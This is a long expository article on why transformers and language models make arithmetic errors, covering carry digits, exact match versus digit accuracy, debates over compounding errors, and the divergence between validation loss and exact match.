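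In the same column, the formula qⁿ gives the right number only because two effects it ignores happen to cancel. Average accuracy over the ten places is 83.65%, and the tenth power of that is 16.8%, the same as the measured exact match. But accuracy varies widely between places, and multiplying the ten separate accuracies gives only 8.2%. Measured exact match is twice as high because wrong digits tended to occur in the same answers.

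### An earlier case: the serial port

Uneven errors were already being masked by averages before anyone trained transformers on multiplication. *Learning Device Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clemens, 2018) trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time, to imitate hardware from records of its inputs and outputs. The hardest device was a simulated 16550 UART, the chip that controls a PC's serial port. At each step the network predicted 22 values, which encoded settings such as word length and transmission speed, as well as the eight bits of any character sent.

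Clemens continued training one of these networks for more than 33,000 passes through the data. Its overall error, a mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, fell to nearly 2 × 10⁻⁵. When the network then had to transmit "Hello World!", it produced "Haxxo Wofxp!".

Half of the twelve characters are wrong, but 85 of the 96 bits in the standard ASCII code are correct. All 11 wrong bits are in the same two of the eight bit positions. The word length, parity and stop bits were right at all three settings that Clemens tried. The speed was 115,285 instead of 115,200 at the best setting and badly off at the other two.

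Plots of the loss for each output showed problems with the same two outputs, the speed and the data. Clemens suspected that the network learned the data bits poorly because few of the random training commands sent any data, so mistakes there barely changed the average loss. When separate networks learned each type of output, the message improved to "Hello w/rld!" at two of the three settings.

### Teaching the running sum

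Bai and colleagues found two ways to get their small model past 1%. One was implicit chain of thought. The model first trained on problems with a chain of thought, which is working written out before the answer, in this case the partial products and their running totals. The researchers then removed eight more tokens of this working with each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the same two-layer architecture got 100% of the test problems right without writing any working.

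The researchers then looked for the running sums t_k inside both models using linear probes, which are linear formulas fitted to a network's internal activations. The probes recovered the sums from the successful model but not from the failed one. The successful model's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the sequence, and its second layer retrieved those needed for the next digit.

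This suggested the other remedy. They attached small linear predictors to two attention heads in the second layer and trained them to output the running sum at each place:

total loss = token loss + λ × (mean squared error of the predicted running sums),

where λ sets the weight of the added term. With no written working at any stage, exact match rose to 99%. The model learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then worked inwards, and learned c₅ last.

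The auxiliary loss did not change the model's two-layer architecture, so two layers must have been enough to compute the products, and ordinary training had failed to find the right weights. The result is weaker evidence about how to fix the problem in general, because the extra loss supplies t_k, and the model then only has to write the last digit of t_k to get each digit of the answer.

Writing out the steps doesn't help much if one of them is still too large. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes six-layer models that wrote out every partial product before giving the answer. For 983 × 43, this means splitting the factors into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3 and multiplying each pair of terms. The models got the digit products and the zeros right, but failed to add up to nine numbers in a single line so consistently that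 exact match on multi-digit products was 0.0%. The paper attributes this to the models' limited depth, although its evidence comes from inspecting the written steps rather than testing models with more layers.

### A space between the digits

*Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication*, a University of Chicago Data Science Institute article about the study by Bai and colleagues, draws a stronger conclusion. It describes a conventionally trained model as trapped, "no matter how long it trains, or how large it scales". Later results suggest that this is too strong.

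In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) also trained small transformers to do four-digit multiplication without writing out intermediate steps. The models had six layers and wrote the highest digit first. They were trained on a million examples, chosen so that problems with many carries were as well represented as problems with few. Exact match reached 1% when the digits were written next to each other. Putting a space token between digits, so that 8331 becomes `8 3 3 1`, raised it to 89%.

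The 89% is the best of three runs with different random seeds. The other two reached 80% and 78%, so the improvement is large in every case. The compact format had only one run, but it failed in much the same way as Bai and colleagues' model, despite having far more training problems and the digits in the opposite order.

With spaces, the models learned the places from the outside in: c₀ and c₇ first, then c₁ and c₆, then c₂ and c₅, and finally c₃ and c₄. Without spaces, the middle places never converged, even over 200,000 training steps. Satariyan and colleagues point out that a model with intermediate exact match has solved several places cleanly and is still failing at a few, rather than being "halfway done", so a researcher can't estimate the remaining training time by extrapolating the average.

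A transformer predicts each token from its internal state at the previous token. In the compact format, the state at one digit has to represent that digit and also help predict the next one. A space gives the model a position with no digit to represent, and the researchers found the carry represented there. The states at these positions form a ring when plotted in two dimensions, and the angle around the ring corresponds to the size of the carry.

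To check that the model uses this information, they paired problems that had the same sum of digit products at c₃ (or the nearest available) but different carries into it. They then copied the state at the space before c₃ from one problem to the other. When they copied the state after the fifth of the six layers, the model wrote the digit implied by the copied carry in 84% of cases. This result doesn't show whether the state holds the carry alone or the whole running sum, because the rest of the sum was matched.

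Most of the errors left at the end of training were in c₃ and c₄, and almost all were off by one. The wrong answer 41769965 for 8331 × 5015, for example, has a 6 instead of a 7 at c₄. A carry estimated one too high or too low would produce such an error. A small error in angle would too, because the models also represent the digits themselves in a circle, in order of value.

It is still unclear why the spaces help. They nearly double the number of positions, which also gives the model more room for computation, and they may make matching places easier to line up. Satariyan and colleagues list these alternative explanations as future work.

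More layers can also help, at least in some setups. On five-digit products, Qiu and colleagues got 0% with one layer, 79.1% with several layers, and 99.9% with several layers and the answer written lowest digit first. Bai and colleagues also wrote the lowest digit first, but got 1% with 12 layers on shorter products. The setups differ in learning rate and training data, among other things, and neither study tests which difference matters. Qiu and colleagues' results do show that transformers can score well above 1% without writing out intermediate steps.

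### The order of learning in addition

In multiplication, models tend to learn the outer digits before the middle ones. But on sums of four numbers up to 999, Zhao and colleagues found that their six-layer models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. The order was the same whether the model wrote the answer starting with the thousands or the units. Starting with the units, as people do on paper, slowed training. Larger models followed the same order, as did a pretrained one with a billion parameters. A model with a different way of representing positions learned the three higher digits but still had a high error rate on the units after more than two million steps.

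Their explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The hundreds digit of one addend helps predict the thousands digit of the sum, since larger addends give larger sums. The units digit of one addend doesn't help predict the units digit of the sum unless the carry is known, because the other addends are random and make every result equally likely. For example, if one of two addends ends in 7 and the units column produces a carry, the sum can't end in 7, 8 or 9. A model that has learned the higher digits, and with them something about the carries, may therefore have a signal for the lower digits that it lacked before.

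Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model failed to learn any of the three lower digits, and its error rates on them stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing. Random targets might have disrupted training in other ways, so the researchers also ran a version that kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss, with the same result. In both experiments the model wrote the thousands digit last, so it could not have read that digit when predicting the lower ones. Randomizing the units digit instead did not harm learning of the other digits.

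This account also fits multiplication. A single input digit does give information about the units digit of the product, because the product is even if either factor ends in an even digit. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the models learned the units digit early and the other digits from the highest place down.

But Qiu and colleagues found the opposite order when they trained a one-layer model to add two five-digit numbers. The loss on the units digit fell much faster than the loss on the other digits. The number of addends can't explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues also saw top-down learning with two. Mutual information with single input digits can't explain it either, because in these sums too, one units digit alone gives no information about the units digit of the answer, yet the model learned that digit first.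 Model depth is one possible explanation, but neither group varied it between one layer and six.

Qiu and colleagues also split their training examples by whether a digit needs no carry, receives one, or receives one and passes it on, as happens all along 44445 + 55555 = 100000. The loss fell first for digits without a carry and then for those that received one. It was much noisier for digits that also passed a carry on. In multiplication by a single digit, the three losses fell one after another, with clear delays. Each attention head in these models covered about three neighbouring digits, too few to follow a carry through a long chain.

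Zhong, who worked on the four-number experiments, concluded in a February 2026 post that transformers are not rule learners unless their training data contains carefully designed reasoning. The order in which the models learn the digits is weak evidence for such a general claim. Zhong reports in the same post that the errors eventually fall to about zero, and a model that learns the units digit last may still end up computing it by the right rule.

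### Is multiplication itself the problem?

Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependencies, in which a digit of the answer depends on tokens scattered over the input. Wei (2026) disagrees in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the long range comes from writing the numbers in a line and asking for the answer in one go. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry.

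Wei's alternative multiplies binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j starts with the product a_i × b_j. At every step, values outside the first column move one cell diagonally towards it, so that products with the same place value end up in the same cell and are added. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after dividing its value by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. When the grid stops changing, the first column contains the answer. Every step uses only a cell and its immediate neighbours.

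A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. Wei then applied it repeatedly to longer problems, and it got every tested product right at every length up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest in training. This is far beyond anything in the transformer experiments. (The tests used 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths.)

The result shows that a very small network can learn an exact rule for multiplication if the layout and the method of computing suit it. The separator experiments also suggest that layout matters, since inserting spaces raises exact match from 1% to 89% without changing the arithmetic.

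But Wei's network had several advantages. The grid already contains all the digit products, training supplied the correct next grid for every step, and binary digits keep the rule simple. Most importantly, the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, reaching 4,106 for 4,096 bits, whereas a transformer that writes a product directly has a fixed number of layers for each digit.

The dependence on distant digits also remains. Changing 3333 × 3 to 3334 × 3 turns 9999 into 10002, so changing the units digit of one factor alters five digits of the answer. In Wei's grid this influence travels one cell at a time, which Wei does not count as a long-range dependency. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement with Bai and colleagues smaller than it looks. Their finding is about transformers that read a line of digits and answer at once, and Wei accepts that the dependency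 is real in that setting.

An older theorem limits how much reordering the input can help with the middle of a product. It applies to ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that read the input bits in a fixed order and branch on each one. *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication* (2026) recounts Bryant's 1991 proof that such a diagram needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes to compute the middle bit of a product of two n-bit numbers, whatever order it reads the bits in. So for long numbers, reordering the input is not enough to make the middle bit easy for a method that reads each bit only once. This doesn't contradict Wei, whose network updates the same cells many times. For four-digit factors, which have at most 14 bits, the bound is less than four nodes, which is too small to tell us much.

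Wei's comparisons suggest that a good layout isn't enough for a transformer either. Wei trained several other networks on the same grid, including transformers and Mamba, a more recent design that reads its input in sequence. They learned to predict a single step with 100% accuracy, but when Wei ran them step after step on numbers longer than those in training, they got none of the products right.

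## Do language models' digit errors occur independently?

The small multiplication models make their errors at particular digit positions, so the formula qⁿ, which gives every digit the same independent chance of being right, describes them badly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in a well-known 2023 argument that autoregressive large language models, which write one token at a time, are "doomed" because their errors compound. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, however small e is. The forum essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a summary of the argument, which adds that halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can manage.

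Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. Under these assumptions, with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct output halves about every 70 tokens.

For a bare number scored by exact match, the third assumption holds by definition, because the model can't change a digit after writing it. Independence is also less important, because the chain rule holds even when errors depend on each other. The formula requires the error rate at each digit, given that the earlier digits are correct, to be the same for every digit and every problem.

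LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). But PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that he was still calling autoregressive language models doomed at a seminar in September 2025.

### Ten thousand sums per model

Addition is a good test because researchers can work out which digits ought to be hard. In the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested each of six language models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, using the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models were already making errors at 20 digits.

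Most mistakes were of two types. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5555550 and 123456 and gets 5679006. Bie and colleagues call an answer misaligned if its first six digits match a sum in which one number is shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

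The other type is the close carry error, in which the model carries a 1 when the digits in a column add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10. Together, the two types accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while the other two models' errors were mostly misalignments.

### A close carry by hand

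In the sum 4627 + 3275 = 7902, two of the four columns are close carries:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Column sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 + 7 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 6 + 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Thousands | 4 + 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Including incoming carries, the tens column sums to 10 and the hundreds column to 9. A model that misses the carry from the tens column makes the hundreds digit one too low and writes 7802 instead of 7902. A model that wrongly carries from the hundreds column makes the thousands digit one too high and writes 8902.

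Language models usually write the highest digit first, so they have to work out each carry before writing the digits it comes from. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how this goes wrong, based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, adding three ten-digit numbers. They define the "carry potential" of a place as the total value of the columns to its right, measured in units of that place. The true carry into that place is the whole-number part of its carry potential. For the hundreds digit above, the carry potential is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the true carry is 1. For the thousands digit, it is 8/10 + 9/100 + 12/1000 = 0.902, so the true carry is 0.

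They hypothesize that the model estimates the potential with some random noise and then rounds the estimate down. Errors should then cluster where the potential is near a whole number, and they did. Even close carries can differ in difficulty. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 (an illustrative value), the model would miss the carry into the hundreds 34% of the time but add a false carry into the thousands only 2.5% of the time.

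This explanation doesn't extend to multiplication, at least in small models. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested it in October 2026 on two-digit products from Qwen3.5-2B, and it fitted worse than a flat line. The errors still had a pattern. Across products of all sizes, the model got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Small models from Meta and Google didn't show this pattern.

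### Counting close carries instead of digits

Bie and colleagues propose a version of LeCun's formula for addition in which n counts close carries instead of digits. They assume that the model makes errors only at close carries, each with probability p and independently of the others, so it gets the whole sum right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Under this model, sums with more close carries should be harder. With p = 0.02, it predicts that a 75-digit sum with no close carries is always right, one with 15 is right 74% of the time, and one with close carries in all 75 columns is right 22% of the time. The digit-based formula predicts the same accuracy for all three.

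However, accuracy averaged over random sums still falls exponentially with length. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 19 make a close carry, with or without an incoming carry. The average accuracy on d-digit sums is therefore about (1 − 0.19p)ᵈ, which is LeCun's formula with an error rate of 0.19p per digit. Plotting average accuracy against length would not distinguish the two models.

To test their version, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They kept only answers that were correct or had a close carry error, and set p, the chance of getting a close carry wrong, to match the share of errors. If errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. With p = 0.05, for example, 5% of answers would go wrong at the first close carry, 2.4% at the fifteenth, and 46% would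 be correct.

The observed distributions were often close to this prediction, and closest for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They differed most clearly at the last close carry, where several models made fewer errors than predicted. This fits with their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

The agreement supports a roughly constant error rate along the sum. But p came from the same answers, so the test checks only where the first errors fall, not whether the formula predicts accuracy for sums with a different number of close carries. The test also leaves out everything after the first error, so it can't show whether one error makes another more likely. It excludes misalignments too, which are the least independent errors.

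### Two groups of wrong answers

A misplaced operand makes nearly every digit wrong, and all these errors have one cause. Bie and colleagues plotted the edit distance between wrong and correct answers for sums of 40 to 80 digits, and the plots for most models had two peaks. Errors involving close carries made up much of the peak at small distances, and misalignments made up much of the peak at large ones.

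Digit accuracy averaged over the two groups doesn't describe either one. Suppose a model does 100 sums with 60-digit answers and gets 10 wrong. A close carry error makes one digit wrong, while a misalignment makes about 54 wrong, since a tenth of the digits match by chance.

| The ten wrong answers | Digit accuracy | Exact match predicted by q⁶⁰ | Actual exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 close carries | 99.8% | 90% | 90% |
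| 5 close carries, 5 misalignments | 95.4% | 6% | 90% |
| 10 misalignments | 91.0% | 0.3% | 90% |

In the mixed case, misalignments cause 98% of the wrong digits. If the model made no close carry errors, exact match would rise from 90% to 95%, but digit accuracy would only rise from 95.4% to 95.5%.

Misalignment also depends on tokenization. GPT-5's tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit tokens, with one or two digits left over at the end when the length isn't a multiple of three. Its accuracy was significantly higher at lengths divisible by three, so a longer sum could be easier than a shorter one, which a constant error rate per digit can't produce. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to group digits in the same way, most often shifted an operand by three places, while the Gemini models, which appear to use single-digit tokens, most often shifted it by one. The models with single-digit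 tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens aren't necessarily worse.

### Errors with a common cause

A different formula assumes that errors within an answer are related. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (January 2026), Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula (1 − e)ⁿ, where n is the number of output tokens, fits their data badly. They suggest that a model's attention to earlier tokens is slightly inaccurate and that the same inaccuracy affects every step, so errors at different tokens aren't independent.

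Their derivation makes four assumptions. On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of a perfect one, and these parameters are the same at every length. It writes a wrong token when the resulting error in its internal state exceeds a threshold. The largest such error in an answer has normally distributed components in k directions, which roughly correspond to the plausible wrong tokens. Finally, the typical size of this error grows in proportion to the length c. The accuracy is then

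a = γ(k/2, k/(2rc²)) / Γ(k/2),

where r is a noise rate, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. (The paper writes q for k.) The ratio is the probability that the squares of k independent standard normal numbers add up to less than k/(rc²).

For k = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table uses r = 0.004, which is close to the values fitted for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on plain addition. It compares this formula with qⁿ, where q is set so that both give the same accuracy at 20 digits.

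| Digits in each number | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raju and Netrapalli, k = 2 | over 99.9% | 91.8% | 46.5% | 14.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Exponential decay, qⁿ | 82.6% | 68.2% | 46.5% | 21.6% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

Under the new formula, accuracy stays near 100% for short problems, where the accumulated error is still below the threshold, and then falls steeply. On very long problems, it falls as a power of the length, which is slower than the exponential decline of qⁿ. With k = 2, each doubling of the length eventually divides the accuracy by four.

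Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning. The formula fitted all three models well on binary addition, multiplication of 7869 by increasingly long numbers, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a dynamic-programming problem and repeated linear calculations. It also fitted list reversal, though it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

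Plain decimal addition was the exception, because the formula fitted Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair them up, add each pair, carry, and reassemble the answer. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

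That result supports their explanation, but the new prompt may instead have helped by preventing misalignments. Bie and colleagues found that most of Pro's addition errors were misalignments, and making the model pair up the digits one by one should prevent many of them. Neither study tests this. The fitted value of k for Pro with the new prompt was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

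It is also unclear how strongly the errors are related. If the inaccuracies were uncorrelated from token to token, the typical error would grow with the square root of the length. Averaged over all tasks and models, a formula based on this assumption fits the data as well as the correlated version does. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the correlated version because its values of k are easier to interpret. Their better evidence that attention causes the errors comes from a prompt that turns the numbers into polynomials, so that each digit is labeled with its place. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with the ordinary one.

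### Hard steps, corrections and repeated mistakes

One reply to LeCun is that only a few tokens are risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide an output of n tokens into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, and easier ones:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

They estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens in ordinary text are key. They also argue that errors cluster because a model that gets a key token wrong then continues consistently with its mistake. They describe the formula as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to any benchmark.

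Concentrating errors on fewer tokens does not alone make the whole output more likely to be right. If 100 tokens each have a 1% error rate, the whole output is right 36.6% of the time. If the same expected number of errors falls on nine key tokens, each with an 11.1% error rate, it is right 34.6% of the time. Reliability on long outputs improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that this is true of ordinary text, where a few facts may determine the rest. It isn't true of random sums, where the number of close carries grows in proportion to the number of digits.

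Another reply is that models can correct themselves. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* pointed out that a model can write a wrong intermediate answer and then correct it, so the chance of a wrong result can fall as the text gets longer. The opposing commenter accepted this for factual errors but maintained that long outputs drift away from the human text the model learned from. Self-correction is the more relevant point for arithmetic. A model that writes out intermediate steps can correct a wrong carry if it does so before writing the final number.

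Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors on single steps add up over a long task. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the length at which the success rate falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p.

At a 50% success rate, a model can complete tasks of 69 steps if its accuracy on each step is p = 0.99, and 693 steps if p = 0.999. Raising single-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long.

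The task needed no planning. The model received a list of common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. It then received one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of the tasks by turn 15.

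Single-step accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even though the researchers judged each update separately from the total before it. Larger models were more accurate after a long correct history, but not after one full of mistakes. Earlier errors did not have this effect on the Qwen3 models with written reasoning.

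This is direct evidence that errors on successive steps are not independent, but it does not explain the low share of flawless tasks. By the time an earlier mistake can affect a later step, the task has already failed. Likewise, if one wrong digit leads to more wrong digits, digit accuracy falls but exact match does not.

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers reasoning models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps.

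### Models from 2026

Newer models make far fewer errors on numbers of moderate length. The informal test *LLM Mental Math* reported on 15 June 2026 that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right (seven problems with factors of up to nine digits, repeated five times each). Written reasoning isn't always necessary. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 reached 98.5% accuracy on a multiplication task without written reasoning.

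The most demanding recent comparison is by Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, who ran 220 problems on 31 October 2026. The models had high reasoning settings and up to 32,768 tokens for each reply, and the paper mentions no tools for these runs. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits, and every sum of up to 100 digits. Their errors were all on longer sums:

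| Correct out of 20, October 2026 | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18 | 9 |

Claude's results match a constant error rate per digit, since a rate that leaves 17 of 20 sums correct at 1,000 digits leaves 19 of 20 correct at 300. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better on the longer sums. With only 20 sums per length, neither result is strong evidence for or against independence. Nine of Gemini's 13 failures came from running out of tokens before finishing, not from digit errors.

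The wrong sums from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits. Mohsenvand doesn't sort the errors by type, but the range suggests that these models still make both errors that affect a few digits and errors that affect most of an answer. For example, a digit dropped partway through a 1,000-digit sum would shift all the digits on one side of it.

Tools remove most of these errors. Bie and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and that it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. It still gave some wrong answers, either because it didn't use the tool or because it miscopied the result.

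## Can exact match improve while validation loss rises or stays flat?

Exact match can improve while the loss on the same problems rises. The loss on a wrong answer has no upper limit, so a model's growing confidence in its wrong answers can add more loss than its newly solved problems remove. This is easy to confuse with cases where the validation problems are so close to the training examples that the model already gets them all right, or where training stops before the answers improve. Loss and exact match can also both stay flat while the network learns parts of the procedure that it will use later.

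### Growing surer of wrong answers

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) trained small transformers on tasks that require recombining learned rules. In CFQ, the model translates an English question into a database query. In COGS, it translates a sentence into a logical formula, so "The puppy slept." becomes `* puppy ( x _ 1 ) ; sleep . agent ( x _ 2 , x _ 1 )`. Both benchmarks have a generalization split, a test set that differs systematically from the training examples, for instance by combining familiar parts in new ways. The paper scored answers by exact match and averaged the loss over tokens, as in the arithmetic experiments.

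On the generalization splits of both benchmarks, loss and exact match rose together during training. To find out why, the researchers tracked the loss on each CFQ test problem separately. They called a problem "good" if the model answered it correctly at any point in training, and "bad" if it never did. The loss on the good problems fell towards zero. The loss on the bad ones rose, in some cases to very high values, and this outweighed the fall on the good ones. The sorting partly explains why the good group improved, since a problem had to be solved at some point to count as good, but it doesn't force the loss on the bad group to rise.

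Two problems are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose a model is certain of all but one digit in each answer, and for that digit it splits its probability between the correct digit and one wrong digit.

| | Probability of the correct digit, earlier | Answer loss, earlier | Probability of the correct digit, later | Answer loss, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.45 | 0.799 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
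| Problem B | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| Mean answer loss | | 1.551 | | 3.507 |
| Exact match, greedy | | 0% | | 50% |

Problem A goes from wrong to right and saves 0.693 nats. Problem B was wrong already and stays wrong, but the model is now almost certain of the wrong digit, which adds 4.605 nats. The mean loss more than doubles while exact match goes from 0% to 50%. (The formula of Veličković and colleagues for yes-or-no decisions describes a similar trade-off between confidence and accuracy.)

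More generally, suppose that a share s of the problems goes from an answer loss of a to almost nothing. The mean loss still rises if the loss on the remaining problems goes up, on average, by more than

a × s / (1 − s).

If the model solves 40% of the problems, about what the best models achieved on one of the hardest CFQ splits, an increase of 0.67a is enough. At 80%, close to the best result on COGS, the required increase is 4a, and at 99% it is 99a. The effect is therefore most likely on test sets where the model still fails often. On the COGS validation set, where the model eventually got every answer right, loss fell as exact match rose.

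Temperature scaling gives a rough check on how much of a rise in loss comes from confidence alone. Dividing every logit by 4 doesn't change which digit is most probable, so the greedy answers stay the same. In the example, this scaling lowers the mean answer loss to 0.86 for the earlier model and 1.17 for the later one. The gap shrinks from 1.96 nats to 0.31.

### A validation set with no mistakes left

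Kim and Linzen, who introduced COGS in 2020, reported 35% exact match on its generalization split. They used early stopping, which ends training when the score on a validation set has not improved for a fixed number of checks. Their validation set was in-distribution, meaning its sentences came from the same source as the training sentences.

When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, exact match rose to 65%. It reached 81% after they also rescaled the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions), kept the learning rate constant and dropped label smoothing, a method that trains a model to be slightly less than certain. Turning off early stopping accounted for 30 of the 46 points gained. The original score was also sensitive to the random seed, and changing the seed in the published code gave 2.5%.

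Growing confidence in wrong answers occurred on the same benchmark, but it can't explain the low score of 35%. Kim and Linzen decided when to stop training by using a validation set, not the loss on the generalization split. Any reasonable model soon gets nearly everything right on that validation set, so it couldn't show further progress.

The same problem affects arithmetic. Csordás and colleagues trained four types of transformer on written questions such as "What is -5 - 110911?", and all four got 100% of the in-distribution validation questions right. On a test set designed to go beyond the training examples, they scored between 89% and 97%. The differences were much larger on SCAN, a benchmark that turns instructions such as "jump twice" into sequences of commands. All four types got 100% on validation, so those scores couldn't be used to pick the best one, but on sequences longer than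 those in training they scored 21%, 30%, 72% and 100%.

### Answers that improve late

During training on PCFG, a benchmark of list operations such as reversing and copying, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, while exact match rose throughout. A researcher who stopped training early, at the first minimum in the loss, would have missed the later gains in exact match. Csordás and colleagues reached 65% on the benchmark's longer problems, where an earlier study had reported 50%, and credited the improvement to training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25.

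The best-known example of late improvement is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. As *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes it, a model first fits its training data perfectly but fails on new problems for a long time, then suddenly solves almost all of them.

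*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a related delay. In one of the paper's tasks, the model turns statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim will bark", it should move "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, would move "can" instead. Both rules fit all the training sentences, so only sentences with a new structure show which one the model has learned.

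Accuracy on such sentences kept improving long after accuracy on ordinary validation sentences had levelled off. If Murty and colleagues had stopped training at the best validation score, average accuracy over ten runs would have been below 40%, counting only the first word of the question. By the end of training, it was close to 90%. On a task about verb tense, average accuracy rose from below 50% to almost 80%.

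In ordinary grokking, the delayed improvement appears on an in-distribution validation set if training continues for long enough. It could not appear there in the sentence tasks, because the model already got the in-distribution validation sentences right.

Late improvement also occurs in language models that act as agents. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. Validation loss started rising after the first few passes through the data, but they found that the success rate could keep improving over 50 passes, with occasional sharp drops.

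Longer training does not always help. Bai and colleagues' multiplication model had the same scores after 60 passes as after 13. In Murty and colleagues' experiments, very shallow and very deep models usually failed to learn the grammatical rule no matter how long they trained.

### Where the delay comes from

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) studies late improvement on a task with carries. The task is one step of the Collatz rule, which halves a number n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. A transformer reads the digits of n in a chosen base and outputs the digits of the next number. For example, 173 becomes 520, so in base 8 the model reads 255 and should output 1010.

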